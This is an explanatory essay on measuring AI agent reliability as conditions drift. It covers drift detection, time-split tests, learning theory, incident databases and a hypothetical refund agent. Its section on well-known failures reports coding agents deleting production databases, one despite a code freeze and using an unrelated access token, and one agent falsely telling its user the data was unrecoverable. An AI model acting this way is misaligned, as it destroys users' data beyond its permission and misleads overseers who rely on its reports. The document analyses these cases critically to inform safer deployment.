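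*Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) notes that such a classifier is meant to detect changes in the inputs, not changes in how often each outcome occurs. For the latter, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) compares a model's predictions in two periods, which requires no new labels. If the refund agent refused 10% of last year's requests and would refuse 14% of this month's, then either more requests deserve refusal or the requests themselves have changed. Tests on an existing classifier's outputs also did best in the experiments in *Failing Loudly*, which applied artificial shifts to two well-known image datasets. But an agent working from an out-of-date policy will refuse the same share of requests as before, so this method, like the index, misses policy changes.

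A recent medical study shows how poorly the size of a shift can predict the damage. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, took a model that looks for tumors in tissue images and used images from three hospitals as the reference. They then drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of two other hospitals, which used different scanners. On two common measures, both hospitals' images differed from the reference by around 25 times the normal variation. A third measure put the second hospital about twice as far away as the first. Yet the model did slightly *better* than before at the second hospital, while at the first its AUC fell by about 0.25. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random tumor image above a random normal one, so 0.5 is a coin toss.)

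The model's confidence was a better guide, because its predictions clustered around 50% at the hospital where it did badly. But two hospitals are not much evidence, and there is no reason to expect a refund agent's confidence to fall when the policy changes if it hasn't been given the new one. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022) describes the general problem that large changes in inputs may do no harm, while imperceptible ones can do a lot if the rule for the right answer has changed.

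### The time-split test

A more direct method is to build or tune the agent on records from one period, score it on later periods and plot how its performance decays. The retailer could give the agent only the policy, instructions and worked examples that existed on March 31 two years ago. It could then have the agent decide the requests from April, May and later months, and compare those decisions with the ones staff made. One curve might reflect a single unusual event, so the retailer should repeat the test from several starting months.

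Two versions are worth running. In one, the agent keeps the March policy throughout. In the other, it receives each new policy on the day it took effect. The gap between the two curves shows how much the retailer would lose by forgetting to tell the agent about policy changes. The second curve shows the decay that remains even when the agent has the current policy, for instance because of new products or new kinds of fraud. If only the first curve rises steeply, the retailer should improve how it communicates policy changes before it tries to improve the agent.

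Time-split tests are harder to do properly with agents than with older models. The order system has to return what it would have returned on the day of the request, not a refund the customer received a week later. The agent's model was also probably trained on some text from after March. That text won't include the retailer's private records, but it might mention a product recall that nobody had heard of on March 31. The test would then show less decay than a real deployment would. Using records from after the model's training avoids this problem, but for a new model there may be only a few months of them.

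### What studies of decay have found

Holzinger and Colletti divided three datasets into periods. They trained each model on everything up to a given period, setting aside 30% of each period's data for testing, and scored it on both earlier and later periods. They define decay as the average score on the last training period minus the average on all later periods.

| Task | Data | Score at the end of training | Decay |
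|---|---|---|---|
| Tell male from female students in yearbook portraits | 37,921 photos, 1905–2013 | 69.3% to 92.8% accuracy | 7.1 to 13.9 points |
| Sort research papers into seven subjects | Titles and abstracts, 2000–2025 | AUC of about 97 to 98 (out of 100) for the main model families | Mostly 2.7 to 3.4 points |
| Predict a star rating from a product review | 300,000 reviews, 2014–2023 | Squared error of 0.68 to 1.02 | Error grows by 0.04 to 0.13 |

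The portrait models that started out most accurate decayed the most. They relied on details around the eyes that were typical of their training years, and those details changed. Models that kept a large pretrained component fixed and trained only a small final layer lost less, between 7.9 and 10.4 points. For the research papers, the pretrained component had already learned the vocabulary, including some from later years. This is probably much of the reason the decay was small.

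The paper correctly concludes that the best model at training time is often the least robust, but that model can still outscore steadier ones later. The leading portrait models fell from about 93% to 79% on later years, while the steadiest fell from 69% to about 62%. The retailer should choose the agent that scores best on later periods, even if its score also drops the most.

The size of the decay also depends heavily on the method of measurement. Holzinger and Colletti mention a drop of roughly 20% on a related paper-sorting task in Wild-Time, a 2022 benchmark. Their own figure is far smaller, but they used seven subjects and a different measure. A retailer can't apply either number to refunds.

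News goes out of date much faster than yearbook portraits. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) compared a news summarization model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. On later news, the old model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 30% higher. The paper also tried predicting future models from the trend in past ones and averaging several past versions, but none of these methods consistently beat using the latest model. Similarly, Google Flu Trends did worse than a rule that repeated the latest week's figure. Without strong assumptions about how the world changes, the past apparently doesn't contain much information about which way the world will change next.

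*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) argues that an agent's error rate may rise because later cases are harder, even if the agent is not out of date. Suppose a retailer tunes an agent in June, and it errs on 3% of June's requests and 5% of December's. If a version tuned on some December requests errs on 4.5% of the others from that month, then harder requests account for 1.5 points of the increase and old tuning for only 0.5. Retuning the agent would barely help, and the retailer may need to send more requests to staff in December.

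An average can also hide a large decline in one subgroup. If the error rate on one type of product jumps from 3% to 23%, and that type accounts for 5% of requests, the overall rate rises by one point, which the retailer could mistake for mild, general decay. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding subgroups in which performance has fallen unusually far, and recommends that experts in the field decide how large the subgroup and the fall must be to matter.

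These studies cover models that make one prediction per case. A refund agent also looks up orders and sends payments, so unlike a model that makes predictions from yearbook portraits, it can fail because the order system changes. The published figures mainly show that decay differs greatly between tasks, so the retailer has good reason to run its own test.

### Late answers, seasons and false alarms

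Some errors take weeks to surface. If 3% of decisions are wrong but only 60% of the errors come to light within a month, the latest month will appear to have an error rate of 1.8%. The curve then dips in the latest month, just when the retailer most wants to know whether errors are rising. To compare months fairly, the retailer can count only the errors that surfaced within, say, 30 days of each decision. This understates every month's errors by a similar amount, so a trend is still visible as long as the delay hasn't changed. This method still misses wrong payments that nobody reports.

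Seasonal differences can be mistaken for lasting change. A classifier can probably tell January's requests from October's easily, because many of January's concern unwanted gifts. The retailer should therefore compare January with the previous January, and run its time-split tests for at least a full year. Three years of records contain only three Januaries, though, and if the carrier went on strike in one of them, only two ordinary ones are left to compare.

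Testing many variables makes false alarms more likely. If the retailer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which *Failing Loudly* also uses, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then uses a threshold of 0.25%, and the overall chance of a false alarm falls to about 5%. Repeating the tests every month raises that chance again, which is one reason live alarms such as CUSUM accumulate evidence over time.

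The correction doesn't stop alarms about real but trivial changes. With 10,000 requests each month, an increase in one reason for returns from 30% to 32% of requests is statistically significant even after correcting for 20 tests, although its PSI is about 0.002. Statistical significance only means the change is probably real, so the retailer still needs its tolerance in dollars to decide whether the change matters.

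### How fast is too fast?

Someone who wants to learn the current right answers from recent cases must decide how far back to look. A few cases give a noisy picture, while many cases include old ones that no longer apply. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, express the trade-off, leaving out constants, as

error ≈ √(d / n) + Dn

Here n is the number of recent cases used, and D is the most that the distribution of cases and right answers can change from one case to the next. The complexity of the rule, d, is its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that rules of this kind can sort in every possible way. For a rule with a single cutoff, such as "refund within so many days", d is 1. The first term is the noise, which shrinks as n grows. The second term is the staleness, which grows with n because the oldest case may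 be out of date by as much as D times n.

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best window:

n = (d / 4D²)^(1/3)

Putting this back into the first formula gives the lowest achievable error:

error ≈ 3 × (dD / 4)^(1/3), or about 1.9 × (dD)^(1/3)

The floor therefore grows as the cube root of dD. With d = 10, it looks like this:

| Drift per case, D | Best window, n | Lowest error |
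|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | About 8,500 cases | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | About 630 cases | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | About 136 cases | 0.41 |

A tenfold increase in drift roughly doubles the floor, and adding more old data cannot lower it. The drift rate in the first row is roughly what the retailer would see if electronics grew from a quarter to half of its requests over a year. At that rate, the best window is nearly a month. The rates in the other two rows would be extremely fast for a retailer with 10,000 requests a month. At D = 0.0001, next month's requests could have nothing in common with this month's.

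### What the theorems assume

In some settings, the error floor grows as a square root instead of a cube root. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, assumed that inputs always come from the same distribution, that every label is correct, and that only the rule for the right answer changes. They defined D as the chance that two successive rules disagree on a random case. They found that an algorithm can keep its error at ε if D is no more than about ε²/d, apart from a logarithmic factor. For two common families of rules, they also proved that no algorithm can tolerate drift faster than a constant times ε²/d. The error floor therefore grows as the square root of dD.

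The floor is lower because one correct label can rule out a wrong rule, so the noise shrinks as d/n instead of √(d/n). *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) gives a trade-off of this form. Without constants and logarithms, it is d/n + Dn, which has a minimum of 2√(dD). For d = 10, the floor becomes about 0.06 at D = 0.0001 and about 0.20 at D = 0.001.

The cube root comes from Barve and Long's *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (1996). They let the inputs and labels drift together and allowed labels that no rule in the family fits perfectly. In that setting, the floor applies to the extra error compared with the best rule in the family, and the tolerable drift is about ε³/d. Mazzetto and Upfal also assume that cases are independent, but their algorithm doesn't need to know the drift rate in advance.

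Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, studied a case in between, where each label has a limited chance of being wrong. With unlimited computing time, an algorithm can achieve the square root of D. But for an important family of rules, they give strong evidence that no reasonably fast algorithm can do better than the cube root of D. Staff who decide refunds make mistakes too, so the cube root is the safer assumption for the retailer.

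A limit on the change per case also describes policy changes poorly. When the return window shrinks, a tenth of the right answers change between one case and the next, and then nothing may change for months. Setting D to 0.1 would cover the jump, but the formula would then give a meaningless error floor above 1. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) instead limits the *total* change over T periods to a budget V, so a single jump counts only once. The paper studies repeated decisions with convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) costs and noisy feedback after each decision. The extra cost, compared with always knowing the best choice, grows as V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) in some settings and as √(VT) in others.

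Dividing the first expression by T gives an average extra loss of (V/T)^(1/3) per period. If V stays at 1 while T grows from 1,000 to 8,000, the average falls from 0.1 to 0.05. If V grows in proportion to T, the average stays the same however long the organization keeps learning. In this sense, an environment changes too fast if it keeps changing at a constant rate and the resulting average loss is more than the organization can accept.

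### Using the theory with a pretrained agent

These theorems all apply to systems that learn a rule from recent labeled cases. A refund agent gets most of its ability from training on other data. It can follow a new return window after reading one sentence, without 600 examples, so it can do much better than the formulas suggest. But it can do worse if nobody updates it, because then it doesn't follow the drift at all. Nobody has a useful value of d for a large language model. If d were anywhere near the number of the model's adjustable parameters, the noise term would be far above 1 for any amount of data the retailer could collect. The theorems also assume that cases are independent, which isn't true when fraudsters copy each other's tricks.

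The trade-off is more useful for measuring the agent than for predicting how well it can learn. An error rate is a single number, so the retailer can estimate it without knowing d. Suppose the true rate is 3% and rises steadily by one percentage point a year, as it did when electronics grew. A longer window reduces random error but adds error from out-of-date results. The total error is smallest with about 16,000 requests, or seven weeks of records, which typically gives an estimate within about 0.2 points of the current rate. A year of records would understate the current rate by half a point.

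The retailer usually won't know how fast the error rate is changing. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm deals with this by starting with a small window of recent cases and doubling it until the longer window's result differs from the shorter one's by clearly more than chance would explain. It then uses the shorter window. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) applies a similar idea to the shares of different categories, such as reasons for returns.

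The retailer can easily run a rough version on the 10,000 requests that staff checked last month. Suppose the agent erred on 3.9% of the last 2,500 and 3.8% of the last 5,000, but on 3% of all 10,000. The first two figures agree, but the third implies an error rate of only 2.2% in the first half of the month, and chance would rarely produce such a large difference between the halves. The retailer should plan for 3.8%, or $22,800 a month in errors instead of $18,000. It should also find out what changed in the middle of the month before it lets the agent pay anyone.

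## Learning from incident histories

The retailer can estimate its agent's ordinary error rate from a few weeks of records, because the agent makes hundreds of ordinary errors a month. Serious errors, such as refunding the same order fifty times or paying the wrong customer, are much rarer. The retailer might see three in a season, or none, and it has to decide how much to conclude from so few.

### Incidents out of how many?

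Three serious errors in 300 requests is a rate of 1%, while three in 30,000 is 0.01%. The retailer can't calculate the rate from a log that lists only failures, so it should log every request, with the date, the agent's decision, the versions of the policy, model and tools, and whether anybody checked the decision. That last entry matters because a payment that nobody checked or complained about may still be wrong.

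Near misses belong in the same count as incidents that cause losses. If a retailer's staff stop an agent from paying the wrong customer, the retailer loses nothing, but the agent has still made the mistake. Once staff stop checking most requests, near misses will almost disappear from the log, even if the agent has not improved.

Public collections of incidents have no such denominator. The AI Incident Database gathers public reports of alleged harms and near harms, and its editors merge reports of the same event. The OECD's automated monitor uses language models to sort news stories into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The database had reached entry 1,470 by the end of April 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026), while the OECD monitor listed about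 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December. Most of that gap must come from how the two collections work. For example, the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the press may return to an incident months or years later, so one incident can become several entries.

Trends in these counts are also hard to interpret. TIME reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because of more media coverage, while the OECD's monitor shows incidents falling as a share of all AI news. These can both be true, and neither measures incidents per use. If incidents rise 50% in a year, the risk per use falls by a quarter if use doubles, but rises by a quarter if use grows only 20%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance, adds that public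 attention inflates the counts at first, and that coverage may decline as AI becomes routine. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes to estimate how much people use each type of system, correct for reporting delays, and use search trends to separate real increases from bursts of attention. This is a sensible approach, but any error in the estimate of use will carry over into the incident rate.

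A collection that covers only agents has the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) cataloged 487 public disclosures. Of the 336 in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. Many of the other records are demonstrations by security researchers, who normally take care not to harm anyone, so the 24% is not an estimate of the chance of harm. The share of records with real harm is 54% for fully autonomous systems and 8% for systems that need a person's approval. However, the approval group contains only two records of attacks or spontaneous failures in actual use, so the comparison is mostly between real events and demonstrations and is not strong evidence for approval steps. Kumar and colleagues say that nobody should estimate failure rates from the registry.

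These collections are much better at showing *how* agents fail. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker. All 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a well-known security benchmark, involve one, so a retailer that tested its agent only on InjecAgent would miss every failure that happens without an attacker. Public entries rarely include enough detail to explain a failure, though. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they lack activity logs, system details and information about tools, all of which developers and deployers can collect.

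### The rule of three

Suppose the agent has made no serious errors at all. That doesn't show that the rate is zero, only that it probably isn't high. Let p be the chance of a serious error on any one request, and assume that requests are independent. The chance of n clean requests in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

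(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. It works well when n is above 30.

To show that a rate is below 1%, the retailer needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) clean requests, which rounds up to 299. The refund agent handles that many in about a day. Another hypothetical agent that approves 20 supplier contracts a month would take 15 months to reach 299.

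| To show a rate below | Clean cases needed | Refund agent | Contract agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1 day | 15 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9 days | 12 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 months | 125 years |

These times are optimistic. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit in the first row, would get through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. If there is one error, the retailer needs 473 cases instead of 299. In the refund example staff catch every error, but if they caught only half, the bound would double to 6/n. If one gang of fraudsters sends 200 nearly identical claims, the retailer learns far less from them than from 200 unrelated requests.

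The bound is also a poor forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such deliberately cautious figures can backfire when people use them in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several of them. Suppose the retailer worries about ten kinds of serious error and has seen none of them in 30,000 requests. The bound for each kind is 1 per 10,000, and the ten bounds add up to 10 per 10,000. But since none of the 30,000 requests had a serious error of any kind, the bound for all ten together is still 1 per 10,000.

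### The lifetime of evidence

The rule assumes that p stays the same throughout. In practice, old cases stop predicting new ones when the environment changes enough, and the time until then is the lifetime of the evidence. If an agent handles v cases a month and its evidence lasts L months, a clean record can never show a rate below about

3 / (v × L)

The returns policy changes about every three months. The refund agent handles 30,000 requests in that time, enough for the retailer to show that the agent's serious error rate is below about 1 in 10,000 before a policy change makes the evidence out of date. If the rules for supplier contracts also change every three months, the contract agent completes only 60 cases between changes, so the retailer can show only that its error rate is below about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 15 months under the same rules, so the retailer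 can't do it, however good the agent is.

Low volume makes checking affordable. Even at $100 per contract, reviewing all 20 costs $2,000 a month, compared with $40,000 for all the refund requests. The organization also gains less by handing over so few cases, so for many small, changeable tasks it makes sense to keep a person checking everything.

### Very low rates

Even 10,000 requests a month is far too few to test for some rare errors. To show that fewer than one request in a million leads to a disastrous error, the retailer would need 3 million requests without one. That would take 25 years, during which the returns policy would change about 100 times.

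Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied this problem for software in aircraft and nuclear plants. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. For such an observer, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance of no failure is one half, so 30,000 clean refund requests give only even odds that the next 30,000 will be clean too. This is consistent with a bound of 1 per 10,000, since errors at that rate would produce three serious errors on average in the next 30,000 requests. Civil aircraft were required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure from testing alone, engineers would need to test for a billion hours without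 failure, or about 114,000 years.

An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program can claim more, but that confidence comes mainly from those reasons and very little from the test. Fixing errors as they appear also has diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time, by the 40th failure, was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times the estimated average.

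In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock made the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for that fleet. The benchmark also changes over time, as human drivers' fatality rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

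Derek Jones, a software engineer, objected on a mailing list that the 400 years depend on an arbitrary choice of 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, covering the same distance takes 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify a mass rollout *beforehand*. An operator can show that a large fleet has been safe only after exposing the public to it. Strigini accepts that it is normally wrong to assume an unchanging system and environment. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because evidence that would be insufficient even if nothing changed is certainly insufficient when things do change.

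None of this sets a universal limit on what testing can show. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini rejected the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, and observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether it scores the answers correctly. A retailer could run 3 million synthetic refund requests in a few days but would learn little about frauds nobody had thought to simulate.

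### Splitting the record by period

Suppose staff check every proposal for three months and find 3 serious errors in 30,000 requests. The observed rate is 1 per 10,000, but with so few errors, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 10,000. If the true rate were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 3 or more errors, and if it were at the upper end, there would be the same chance of seeing 3 or fewer.

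Suppose the retailer checks the dates and finds that 2 of the 3 errors occurred in the 1,500 requests that arrived just after policy changes.

| Period | Requests | Serious errors | Rate per 10,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after policy changes | 1,500 | 2 | 13 | 1.6 to 48 |
| All other times | 28,500 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.01 to 2.0 |
| Whole record | 30,000 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 2.9 |

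The estimated error rate is nearly 40 times as high just after a policy change. Both intervals are too wide for the exact figure to be reliable. But if policy changes made no difference, each error would have a 5% chance of falling just after one, and the chance of at least two of the three doing so would be only 0.7%.

That is fairly strong evidence if the retailer suspected policy changes before it looked. As with the drift tests, the evidence is weaker if someone first tried other splits, such as by weekday or carrier. With ten independent splits, the chance that at least one looks this striking is about 7%. The retailer wrote its dependency list before it saw the errors, so it should split the record by the changes on that list and check any other pattern against later data.

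The split also changes the forecast. If the policy team makes changes more often, and 20% of requests arrive just after a change instead of 5%, the overall rate will rise to about 3 per 10,000, much as the ordinary error rate rose when electronics became more common.

### Discounting old records after a change

After a change, the retailer should first ask which requests it affects, then decide how much of the old record still counts. When the return window shrinks to 30 days, nine requests in ten are outside the affected group. Their record can probably stand, although a shorter window also gives more customers a reason to lie about when their parcel arrived. For the other tenth, the retailer has to start a new record. It receives about 33 such requests a day, so collecting 299 clean ones takes about nine days.

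Some changes, such as a new model, affect everything. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. The old record may still be worth something, so one option is to give each old case a weight between 0 and 1. Applying a weight of 0.5 to errors and clean cases alike turns 3 errors in 30,000 requests into 1.5 in 15,000, which leaves the estimated error rate unchanged but widens the interval around it.

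Here is how the weight affects the 95% upper bound for two agents with clean records. The refund agent has 30,000 old cases and 10,000 new ones, and the contract agent has 200 old and 20 new.

| Weight of each old case | Refund agent | Contract agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.012% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.0075% | 1.4% |

The retailer can discard the refund agent's old record, because a month of new requests already gives a low bound. For the contract agent, nearly all the confidence depends on the weight, which is largely a matter of opinion. A time-split test on earlier changes can inform that opinion by showing how well results from before a change predicted results after it.

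If changes are small and frequent, a case's weight can decline steadily with age. If the weight halves every three months, the contract agent's effective record never exceeds about 87 cases, however many years it runs, and the bound never falls below about 3.5%.

### What caused four well-known failures

Incident histories can also help reviewers decide what kind of failure to prepare for. The environment may have changed since the test, the agent may have had more permission than its task required, or it may not have been capable enough. To tell these causes apart, reviewers can ask whether the failure would still have happened if the environment had stayed the same, if the agent had had narrower access, or if the agent had been more careful.

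In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted his live production database even though he had declared a code freeze. SFist (2025) reports that it also disregarded an instruction to show him every proposed change first. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored. According to Fortune (2025), he restored it anyway, and Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked.

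The freeze changed the rules, but Lemkin had told the agent about it, so the agent had up-to-date information. It could have followed the instruction and did not, which is a weakness in capability. It also had access to live data while doing development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this should never have been possible, and the company began separating development databases from production ones. That separation would have protected the data even if the agent had ignored the freeze.

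The PocketOS case is better documented, because both PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the events of April 24, 2026, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers try out changes. It ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

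Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's about the token and the deletion. Crane had written that every Railway token gave full access and that his latest recoverable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, although the setup process didn't make the choice obvious, and that Railway later recovered all the data. Deletions through the website had a 48-hour grace period, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. On May 1, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same grace period for the API.

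Mismatched credentials, which may have been a small change in the environment, triggered the PocketOS failure, but the danger already existed. On April 13, eleven days earlier, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API command. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer asked for the data back, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The customer doesn't mention an AI agent, so people could apparently make the same mistake. In another thread, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reports asking an agent to analyze a connection error, after which it deleted the disk and set up an empty one. Excess permission explains the PocketOS case best, with the agent's poor judgment a close second.

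Crane relies heavily on the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation that may not be true. Replit's agent was wrong about something as simple as whether the data could be recovered. Logs of what the agent did, and of what its token allowed, are far more useful.

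Zillow's losses in 2021 are the best example of a changing environment, although they predate today's agents. The American property company used computer forecasts to decide what to offer for homes, which it then repaired and resold. That November it announced it would close this business and wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Prices were still rising, but more slowly, so homes Zillow had bought in the summer were worth less than it had expected. Volatility was clearly part of the cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Zillow's rival Opendoor bought homes in the same market and stayed in the business. Zillow had also bought thousands of homes in a single quarter, before it could find out whether its forecasts were right.

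| Case | Change in the environment | Excess permission | Weak capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Minor: the agent knew of the freeze | Major | Major |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Minor: a credential mismatch | Major | Major |
| Railway customer's disk, 2026 | None reported | Probable | Probable |
| Zillow, 2021 | Major | Major: it bought very fast | Possible |

Volatility was therefore not the main cause of the failures that involved AI agents. Atherton's roundup suggests the same. Seven of the 109 entries that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026 concern agents failing at ordinary work. One agent deleted a whole drive while trying to clear a cache, and another deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. None of Atherton's short descriptions mentions a change in the environment.

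This is a reason to fix an agent's permissions before worrying about drift. It doesn't show that drift is harmless, because the press is much more likely to cover a deleted database than an agent that applies last month's returns policy. The outdated policy in the earlier example costs $58,200 a month, but journalists would probably not hear of it because the money goes out in ordinary-looking payments of about $60 each.

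Labels in public databases can point to the wrong remedy. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) has a machine-generated label that classifies the PocketOS incident as "lack of capability or robustness". Someone who relied on that label might buy a better model, whereas Railway's remedy was to add a delay before deletion. Entries can also be out of date. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, and its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) refers to significant data loss, although both customers got their data back.

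### Unreported failures, surveys and quiet periods

Most failures probably never reach a public collection. Atherton calls the database's entries a fraction of what happens. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that databases built on news coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Even car crashes, which police and insurers record, are undercounted. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate of 382 crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the 190 that are reported. A retailer that finds no public incidents involving refund agents has therefore learned almost nothing about how often these agents fail.

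Surveys go wrong in the opposite direction. Companies that sell security software for agents often ask firms whether one of their agents has ever "gone rogue" or acted outside its instructions, then publish the share that say yes. These companies benefit from a high number, and respondents may count anything from a deleted database to an odd email. But the figure would mislead even if everyone answered honestly and used the same definition. A firm with 120,000 cases a year and one serious error per 100,000 cases has a 70% chance of at least one such error that year. A firm with 240 cases a year and one serious error per 1,000 has a 21% chance. The first firm is much more likely to say yes, even though its agent's error rate is a hundred times lower.

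Quiet periods in the retailer's own log can also mislead, because staff may have stopped checking or recent errors may not have surfaced yet. After handover, staff could still check a random 20 requests a day, or 600 a month, for $2,400. That is plenty for measuring ordinary errors. But if the sample contained no serious errors, the upper bound on their rate would be 0.5%, or 50 per 10,000, so the retailer couldn't tell whether the rate had risen from 1 per 10,000 to 10.

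Even a fully checked record can show no serious errors simply because policies didn't change during the period it covers. Suppose the policy team makes no changes for three months. At the lower rate of 0.35 per 10,000, the retailer expects about one serious error in that time and has roughly a one in three chance of seeing none. If it sees none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per 10,000, but that bound applies only to periods without policy changes. The retailer has seen no new requests from just after a change, so its best estimate for those is still 13 per 10,000. If it stops checking because of the error-free quarter, it may do so just before the next policy change.

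## Testing the agent under changed conditions

The retailer can test how its agent copes with a policy change before the next one happens by making changes in a copy of its systems, where a wrong payment costs nothing. It starts by repeating identical requests, then rewords them, breaks or alters the tools, and replays a past period that contained a real change. Finally, it runs the agent on live requests beside staff, without letting the agent pay anyone. The simplest tests come first because their results are needed to interpret the later ones. If the agent gives different answers to identical requests, a different answer after a tool change may not be due to that change.

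### Repeating identical requests

Suppose the retailer picks 200 past requests with known answers and runs the agent five times on each. Its software must restore the order records before every run, or the agent will find on its second attempt that the customer already has a refund.

Two agents that both succeed on 90% of runs can behave very differently. One might always fail on the same tenth of the requests. The other might have a 90% chance of success on every request, in which case it gets a given request right eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with a consistency score. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, the score for that task is

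(2p − 1)²

and the agent's overall score is the average across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails on the same requests therefore scores 1, while an agent with a 90% chance on every request scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64.

The score is easy to misread when the success rate is high. An agent with 90% success can't score below 0.64, and an agent with 97% success, like the refund agent, can't score below 0.88. A retailer might be pleased with 0.88, although it means that the errors are as scattered as possible. Testing each task only five times also inflates the score. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run has a 59% chance of succeeding all five times and getting a perfect score for that task, so its average is about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

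Scattered errors cost the same $18,000 a month as predictable ones, but they are harder to deal with. If all 300 errors came from one recognizable kind of request, and the agent always failed on that kind, staff could review those requests for $1,200. Scattered errors also let dishonest customers gain by trying again. If an agent is right 90% of the time, a customer who submits the same bad claim eight times has a 57% chance of being paid at least once.

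Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest measuring how often *all* repeated runs succeed, and counting a run as a success only if it leaves the records in the right state with no side effects. By that standard, a run fails if the agent pays the right refund but also overwrites the customer's address.

### Rewording requests and breaking tools

Next, the retailer rewords the same requests without changing their meaning, and then makes the tools time out, return errors or present dates differently. Rabanser and colleagues ran these tests on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks, which include refunds and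 cancellations.

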